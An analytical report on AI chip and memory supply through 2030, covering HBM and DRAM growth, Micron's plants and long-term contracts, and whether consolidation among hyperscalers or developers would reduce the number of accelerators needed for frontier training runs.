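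At the B300's ratio, HBM output would have to grow 36% a year from 2026 to 2030. Plans for 2027 come close to that. HBM's share of DRAM wafers is set to rise from 20% to 30%, which means at least 50% more wafers for HBM. Output will grow by less than that because HBM4 needs more area per bit. Industry estimates put Samsung's HBM production at about 180,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027, a 39% increase. HBM4 and HBM4E should also grow from 40% to 80% of its HBM shipments. If those types need four times the area per bit of ordinary DRAM and older HBM needs three times, Samsung will make only about 24% more HBM, measured in bits. The same adjustment would reduce a 50% increase in wafers across the industry to about a 34% increase in bits.

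AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Rubin racks has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as in the previous generation. A rack with 72 Rubin GPUs has 36 of these processors, so it holds about 55 terabytes of ordinary memory, along with 21 terabytes of HBM. The ordinary memory takes about two thirds as many wafers as the HBM. If every accelerator were like Rubin, AI racks would take about 38% of DRAM capacity in 2030, compared with 23% for HBM alone. Moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM can therefore leave AI companies short of ordinary memory.

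### New plants

Micron has set dates for several new sites.

| Micron site | Purpose | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | HBM packaging | Contributing from the first half of 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM, in an existing plant | Significant shipments from mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first plant | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second plant | DRAM | First wafers in late 2028 |
| New York, first plant | DRAM | Supply from 2030 |

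Micron is also adding cleanroom space in Hiroshima, Japan, and building a second cleanroom at Tongluo, about the same size as the existing one. It described these projects to investors without saying how many wafers they would produce.

The two larger makers are building mainly in South Korea. As of November 2025, Samsung planned to start operating its P5 plant in Pyeongtaek in 2028. SK Hynix was equipping its M15X plant in Cheongju and planned to open the first of four large plants in Yongin in 2027.

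A plant that produces its first wafers in late 2028 may not reach full output until 2030. The first New York plant will probably contribute little in 2030. Most of the growth by then must therefore come from sites already under construction and from converting existing ones. According to Micron, memory makers are already moving cleanroom space from flash storage to DRAM, which makes flash scarcer.

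Micron says shortages of skilled construction workers, slow permits and a lack of electricity are holding up new plants. Each new DRAM process also increases the number of bits per wafer by less than earlier ones did, so makers need more factory space for the same growth in output. Doubling capacity by 2030 is therefore plausible but not easy.

Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. In September 2026, Micron expected supply to be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026. *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible market downturn in 2029. Micron benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they sign contracts earlier and accept higher prices. A downturn in 2029 would not necessarily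 help AI companies in 2030, since memory makers might respond by delaying equipment for their new plants.

### Long-term contracts

Micron has persuaded customers to take on some of the risk of new plants. By June 2026 it had signed 16 take-or-pay agreements. Those with the car industry generally last three years, and the others typically run until the end of 2030. The largest contracts set both a minimum and a maximum price. By the end of September Micron had 26 agreements with a minimum value of about $150 billion, according to 鲍's *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. Customers had also pledged $32 billion in deposits and other financial commitments.

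These contracts seem to be increasing investment. Micron spent about $27 billion on plants and equipment in its 2026 financial year, up from an original plan of $18 billion. It plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of the 2027 financial year and more in the second half. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, so it will add little to supply before 2028.

The $150 billion guaranteed minimum gives Micron limited protection. It is spread over several years but equals less than nine months of sales at the rate of Micron's latest quarter, when revenue was $54 billion. If prices collapsed, Micron would still have to find buyers for much of its output.

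Contracts can also make it harder to move wafers to HBM. Micron's agreements cover ordinary DRAM and flash as well, and some of the customers make cars or consumer devices. The first 16 agreements covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM output. Until these contracts end, Micron can't switch the wafers it needs for them to HBM, even if accelerator designers offer a higher price.

### Designs that use less HBM

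Designers could reduce the amount of HBM needed much sooner than memory makers can build plants. TrendForce suggests that cloud companies may put less HBM in future chips, or build chips with a model's structure fixed in the circuits. TrendForce also reported in August that Nvidia was considering less HBM for Rubin Ultra.

If Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as Rubin, cutting its planned memory by a quarter would leave about 86 gigabytes per H100e. At that ratio, ten times the computing power would need 2.6 times the HBM of 2026 instead of 3.4 times. HBM would then take up about 34% of DRAM capacity in 2030 rather than 46%, close to the share Samsung's Kim expects as early as 2027.

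With less memory per chip, operators would also have to spread a model over more chips or serve fewer users at once.

Reading a prompt would suffer less from a cut in HBM, because a model can process many of the prompt's tokens together, which makes speed depend more on arithmetic than on memory. Operators could use chips with little or no HBM for that stage and keep the HBM for writing the answer. Such savings could allow a tenfold increase in H100e with much less than ten times the HBM. But if designers cut memory across all their chips, the industry's capacity to run long agentic tasks would probably grow less than tenfold.

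## Whether consolidation among hyperscalers would lower the requirement

If fewer companies controlled the world's accelerators, one developer could gather enough for a very large training run from a smaller world total, so TSMC and the memory makers would have less to build for that purpose. But quadrupling the largest developer's share would save only about a year and a half of production growth at the recent rate, and it can happen only once. Consolidation would also leave the number of accelerators needed to serve customers almost unchanged.

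### The share argument

A training run ties up a certain number of accelerators for several months. No developer controls all the world's accelerators, so the world needs more than the run does:

Accelerators the world needs = accelerators the run needs ÷ the largest developer's share

Epoch AI used this reasoning in its 2024 forecast. It expected a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations to be possible by 2030. If each H100 achieved 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, finishing the run in six months would take 16 million H100s, a number Epoch rounded to almost 20 million. It assumed that one developer could obtain at most 20% of the total, so the world would need about 100 million H100e. The total would be 50 million with a 40% share and 200 million with a 10% share.

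The world had about 40 million H100e in September 2026. If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 50 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million in September 2027. Doubling the developer's share from 20% to 40% would therefore bring the run forward by about nine months.

The formula gives a stock of accelerators, because a developer can train on chips bought in several years. Chip designers may sell about 33 million H100e in 2026. Even if annual output stayed at that level, the stock would pass 100 million in mid-2028. The simple version of the argument therefore doesn't require a tenfold increase in annual output.

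### How many chips a developer can spare

The simple version also assumes that the developer uses all its chips for one run. In practice it needs many of them to serve customers and try out new ideas:

Accelerators the world needs = accelerators the run needs ÷ (developer's share × fraction of its chips used for the run)

Epoch set this fraction at 80% in its main forecast, assuming that developers use about as much computing power to serve a generation of models as they used to train it. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, a developer needs one unit to serve last year's models for every four it uses to train new ones, so training takes four fifths of the total.

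More recent evidence suggests a lower fraction. Epoch AI found that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve users and the other half for research and development. Research and development includes far more than final training runs, which used a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Dean assumed that training runs would use 40% of the leading company's computing power until 2026, falling to 20% by the end of 2027 as the company devoted more chips to experiments.

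OpenAI's split and Dean's percentages are averages over a period, whereas Epoch's 80% applies when a large run begins. A developer can move chips from other work for a while, so the peak share could be well above the average. But a company with paying customers can hardly withdraw most of its service for six months.

The next table shows how many million H100e the world would need for a run that takes 20 million.

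| Developer's share of the world's chips | 80% of its chips on the run | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 125 | 250 | 500 |
| 40% | 63 | 125 | 250 |
| 80% | 31 | 63 | 125 |

Doubling the fraction of chips used for the run has the same effect as doubling the developer's share, without a merger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly argues that even if a developer's total computing power grew more slowly, it could keep scaling up its training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving them a larger fraction of that power.

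A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. Training for nine months instead of six would reduce the 16 million H100s in Epoch AI's example to about 11 million. But developers have little room left to extend training. Epoch estimates that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that, waiting for better chips and methods usually makes more sense than starting early and training longer, so larger runs will then need more chips.

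If annual output grew tenfold, a developer could train the model without any consolidation. Suppose output grows at a slowing rate but still reaches a little over ten times its 2025 level in 2030. The world would then have about 450 million H100e. A developer with 11% of them, OpenAI's approximate share at the end of 2025, could put 20 million on one run by using 40% of its chips.

If output instead stayed at 33 million H100e a year, the chips sold from 2026 to 2030 would total 165 million. The same developer could then spare only about 7 million for the run, and would have to raise its share from 11% to 30% to reach 20 million. Consolidation could therefore make up for stalled production, but only for training one very large model.

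### One machine's share of a year's output

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares what the largest single machine needs with one year's chip production. In its data, the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019. xAI's Colossus was the largest in March 2025, with 200,000 chips. If the trend continues, the largest supercomputer in June 2030 will have about 2 million chips with the computing power of 20 million H100s, the same amount as Epoch's training run.

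Pilz and colleagues estimate that the industry will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. The machine would use between 1% and 27% of them. The low estimate assumes 30% annual growth from 2 million chips a year, which already looks too cautious. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone were running at 3.2 million a year in the third quarter of 2026, so the share is likely to be well below 27%.

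This test is less demanding than the share formula because it measures only whether factories could make enough chips for one machine. It leaves out the chips the buyer needs for other work and those every other customer would want in the same year. But it shows that a single project of this size need not take most of the world's production.

Electricity is a bigger problem for such a machine, which would need about 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues expect developers to spread training over several sites instead, which would make a company's total computing power a better measure of what it can train than its largest machine.

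Current plans are consistent with this. Epoch AI has found that the size of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months. But it expected the largest in July 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, to have only 1.1 million H100e, and Meta's planned Hyperion site to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. A run on 20 million H100e would need six sites as large as Hyperion.

### Owners and users

The share in the formula is the share a developer can use. A merger between hyperscalers changes who owns accelerators, but it may not change that share for any developer.

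OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. According to Epoch AI's list of large data centres, Anthropic uses sites owned by Amazon, SpaceX and Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. OpenAI uses sites owned by Microsoft and Oracle, and G42 is building one for it in the United Arab Emirates. If Microsoft and Oracle merged, OpenAI would rent from one company instead of two but would still use the same number of accelerators.

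A developer can also gain chips without a change of ownership. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in 2026, it added about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of what it had used at the end of 2025.

Google could most easily turn ownership of computing power into a larger share for one developer. At the end of 2025, its laboratory DeepMind probably used about 10% of the world's running computing power, while Google as a whole owned about a quarter of the total. Google could have more than doubled DeepMind's share by giving it all of the company's computing power, but it would have had to turn away cloud customers and shut down the AI behind its search results and advertisements, which pay for much of its investment.

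Some chips would be hard to reassign even then. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Contracts commit many of the other chips for years. Consolidation among hyperscalers would therefore raise the largest developer's share only if the merged company chose to favour one developer and could free the chips.

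### When customers set the requirement

The share argument is based on the assumption that accelerators are made for the largest training run. A rival view is that companies buy them for all their workloads combined, mainly to run models for customers. On this view, consolidation would change who owns the chips but not how many are needed.

Both can be true at once, because the world needs enough accelerators for whichever demand is greater:

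Accelerators the world needs = the larger of total use and [accelerators the run needs ÷ (share × fraction)]

If one developer held a larger share of the world's chips, the world total needed to support its training run would fall, but the total needed for all uses of AI would not. Suppose that all uses together occupy 400 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2030. A developer that holds 10% of the world's chips and puts 40% of them on a training run of 20 million H100e would need a world total of 500 million. Raising its share to 12.5% would cut that to 400 million. Any further increase in its share would not lower the requirement, because all uses together would still need 400 million.

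Customer demand has grown fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This growth makes it more likely that total use will set the requirement.

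The combined revenue total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. You and Bye think the acceleration in revenue in 2026 could be a temporary result of coding agents becoming good enough for everyday work. If sales levelled off, training would account for more of the demand for chips, and the share argument would matter more. But developers would then find it harder to pay for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which Epoch expected to need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

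A merger between developers, rather than hyperscalers, could reduce total use somewhat, because each developer now trains its own models and runs its own experiments, and some of that work must be duplicated. If the five largest developers all divided their chips between uses as OpenAI did, they used about 3.1 million H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used about 0.9 million. A merged company that did no more of this work than OpenAI had done would free 2.2 million H100e, or 14% of the world's running total, which is a rough upper limit on the reduction.

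At the recent rate of growth, the industry adds that much in about two months. The actual saving would be smaller, because rival teams try different ideas and only part of their work is duplicated. A merged developer would also have a strong incentive to use the freed chips for larger models.

The possible saving would grow if frontier developers came to use most of the world's computing power. If two developers of equal size used 80% of it and each spent half its share on research and training, ending that work at one of them would free 20% of the total.

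### What a larger share is worth

A developer whose share of the world's chips rose from 20% to 80% would have four times as many chips from the same world total. The next table shows how long production growth would take to provide the same increase.

| Growth in the world's computing power a year | Years of growth equal to a fourfold larger share |
|---|---|
| 150% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3.4 |
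| 25% | 6.2 |

Consolidation therefore helps most if supply grows more slowly than expected. If TSMC and the memory makers could expand output only enough for the stock to grow 25% a year, a developer that quadrupled its share from 20% to 80% would gain the equivalent of more than six years of growth. It could not repeat this gain, because going from 80% to 100% would increase its share by only a quarter.

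In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered an extreme case in which the US government starts a national project, pools the private sector's AI computing power and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They estimated that pooling alone would multiply the computing power of the largest American project four- to fivefold, and thought this would move AI scaling forward by about a year.

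The estimate is shorter than a year and a half because it is based on training runs, which have grown about fourfold a year, faster than chip production. At chip production's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a four- to fivefold gain equals 1.5 to 1.8 years of growth.

Berg and Ho expected the project to have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. With the chip speed and utilisation in Epoch's 2024 example, the same chips would perform just under 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is still the size of run Epoch expected by 2030.

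If the five hyperscalers kept the 71% share they had at the end of 2025, they owned about 28 million H100e by September 2026. The industry thus reached the total that had been forecast for the national project more than a year early, through ordinary growth. But the chips were divided among many users, so no developer could have trained a model on all of them.

### How soon the headroom could run out

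Consolidation among users is already under way. In May 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that the largest developers could keep growing faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. The share they do not yet use limits how long they can do this.

Epoch gave a hypothetical example in which two developers together use 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadruples each year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. If the two were equal in size, each would go from 10% to 40%.

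OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly followed this path so far. They used about 18% of the world's running total at the end of 2025, and Dylan Patel estimated in August 2026 that they would take about 30% of the computing power added that year. If the running total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, their combined share would be about a quarter by the end of the year, compared with 27% in Epoch's illustration. The comparison is approximate because Patel counts in gigawatts.

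The headroom could also disappear sooner. The world's total has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the tripling in the illustration. If the two developers still grew fourfold a year, their share of it would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years. This is plausible for Anthropic at least, whose spending on computing is growing fourfold a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI expected to have more than 10 gigawatts of data centres in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

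However, taking chips from other users gets expensive. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Much of the remaining computing power is under long-term contract. Companies that lose chips usually still want them, so they place new orders or bid up prices.

Once the headroom is gone, the developers can grow only as fast as the world's stock. Epoch AI calculated that fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

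Headroom therefore delays the developers' need for new factories but does not remove it. On the timings above, the headroom would run out between 2029 and 2031. TSMC needs four or five years to plan, build and fill a factory, so if it waited until then to expand, the new capacity would arrive well into the 2030s.

### Pooling and idle chips

Consolidation might also change how efficiently owners use their accelerators. The possible gains are inferred, because no merger between hyperscalers has tested them.

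The best reason to expect consolidation to lower the requirement is that demand fluctuates. A company that serves users needs spare accelerators for busy periods, and companies that share their spares need fewer in total if their busy periods fall at different times. For example, if ten services each need 100,000 accelerators on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000, and each keeps two standard deviations in reserve, they need 1.4 million in total. If their demand varies independently, a shared pool needs about 1.13 million, or 20% less.

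Real demand doesn't vary independently across services, because many customers work the same hours. If all ten services were busiest at the same moment, pooling would save nothing. Developers can also use idle accelerators for other work, such as experiments, so reserve capacity is rarely wasted entirely.

Much of the pooling already happens without mergers. Cloud companies rent the same fleet to many customers, and developers pool their own work across the fleets they rent. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript of a discussion, a speaker from Anthropic describes software that assigns each task to the type and generation of chip best suited to it. A merger would add only the pooling that rental contracts and this kind of software cannot achieve.

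Larger services can also process requests in larger batches, but this advantage fades quickly with size. Epoch AI calculates that an H100 spends as long on arithmetic as on fetching parameters when it processes about 330 tokens at a time. The calculation was for training, but it roughly applies to serving too. A service with millions of users can easily fill batches that large, so combining two such services would gain little.

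### Bargaining and investment

Fewer, larger buyers might also change how much capacity TSMC builds. Hyperscalers mostly deal with TSMC through Nvidia, Broadcom and other chip companies, which place the orders. A merged hyperscaler would therefore gain bargaining power over those companies first, and over TSMC only through them.

A very large buyer could push for lower prices, which would leave suppliers with less profit and less reason to expand, but TSMC is in a strong position to resist while demand far exceeds supply. Nvidia has an interest in preventing such a buyer from emerging. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is financing neoclouds to create a "multipolar world" with many customers for Nvidia.

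A large buyer could instead use its size to get more factories built. In the earlier example, TSMC would reject a plant with a 40% chance of use because it would expect to lose $200 million on it. If one customer stood to earn $3 billion from the chips, its expected gain would be $1.2 billion, so it could cover TSMC's expected loss and still expect to gain $1 billion. A customer that wanted only a tenth of the output would expect to gain $120 million and could not justify paying the $200 million alone.

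Ten small customers could solve this by paying $20 million each. Take-or-pay contracts serve much the same purpose, and Micron has signed 26 of them without any of its customers merging. Consolidation would make such a deal easier to negotiate but isn't essential.

Larger companies can also place firmer orders because they can survive a mistake. Anthropic ordered cautiously because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew later than expected. Patel thinks this left it short of computing power compared with OpenAI. A company like Google, with large profits from other businesses, could have taken the risk more easily.

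Yet independent developers have also made enormous commitments to buy compute. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, Anthropic's agreements were worth about eight times its reported annualized revenue of $65 billion in July 2026. Commitments that large give cloud companies good reason to order chips early, if Anthropic can pay.

A small number of buyers would also expose TSMC to sudden cuts. If each of four equal customers had an independent 20% chance of halving its orders, the chance of all four doing so would be 0.16%, compared with 20% for a single customer. The difference would be much smaller in practice, because all four would depend on the same AI market and would tend to cut orders at the same time. But TSMC already worries about idle plants, so it might still build less for one customer than for four.

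### Fewer chip designs

A merged hyperscaler might stop developing one of its chips. If Google and Amazon combined, for example, they could keep either the TPU or Trainium and save the cost of designing the other. TSMC would have fewer products to plan for, and a shortage of one component would be less likely to leave finished dies for another unused.

Dropping a chip design saves wafers only if the chip that replaces it does more work per wafer, and rated speeds give little reason to expect that. A 3 nm wafer of TPUv7s provides about 32 H100e, the same as the average accelerator wafer in 2025.

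How well a chip suits the models that run on it may matter more. Patel argues in the Sequoia Capital interview that designing models, software and chips together can produce far larger gains than faster chips alone. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, designed its model around Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and the model runs poorly on TPUs. OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do, so the two companies tend to favour different hardware.

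Consolidation could lower or raise the number of accelerators needed, depending on how well the chips suit the models. One developer with one family of models could tailor a chip to them and need fewer accelerators for the same work. But if several developers had to share a single design, those whose models it suited badly would need more. A fault in that design would also affect all of them. When Nvidia's GB200 racks overheated in early 2025, Google could still rely on its TPUs.

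### Competition law and national projects

Antitrust authorities would probably object to a merger between two hyperscalers. US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the European Union and other governments also review large mergers. A long court case could use up much of the time left before 2030.

They would also have an economic reason to object, because a dominant cloud company could charge more for computing power. Customers would then buy less, and the world would need fewer chips, but only because people were using less AI than they would at a competitive price.

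Renting avoids most of these obstacles, which is another reason to expect use to become concentrated before ownership does. Anthropic, for example, could use Colossus 1 without buying SpaceX. Competition authorities can also examine exclusive contracts and investments, but a rental agreement is much easier to make and to end than a merger.

A government could consolidate further than any company. Berg and Ho note that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI. They describe how the government could speed up power supplies for such a project by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of others. They don't predict that the project will happen, and they warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons to start it, could cut off the supply of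 chips.

A national project with Apollo's peak share of the economy would spend about $244 billion a year. The AI industry's capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so such a project would change who controls accelerators much more than it would change how many the industry makes.
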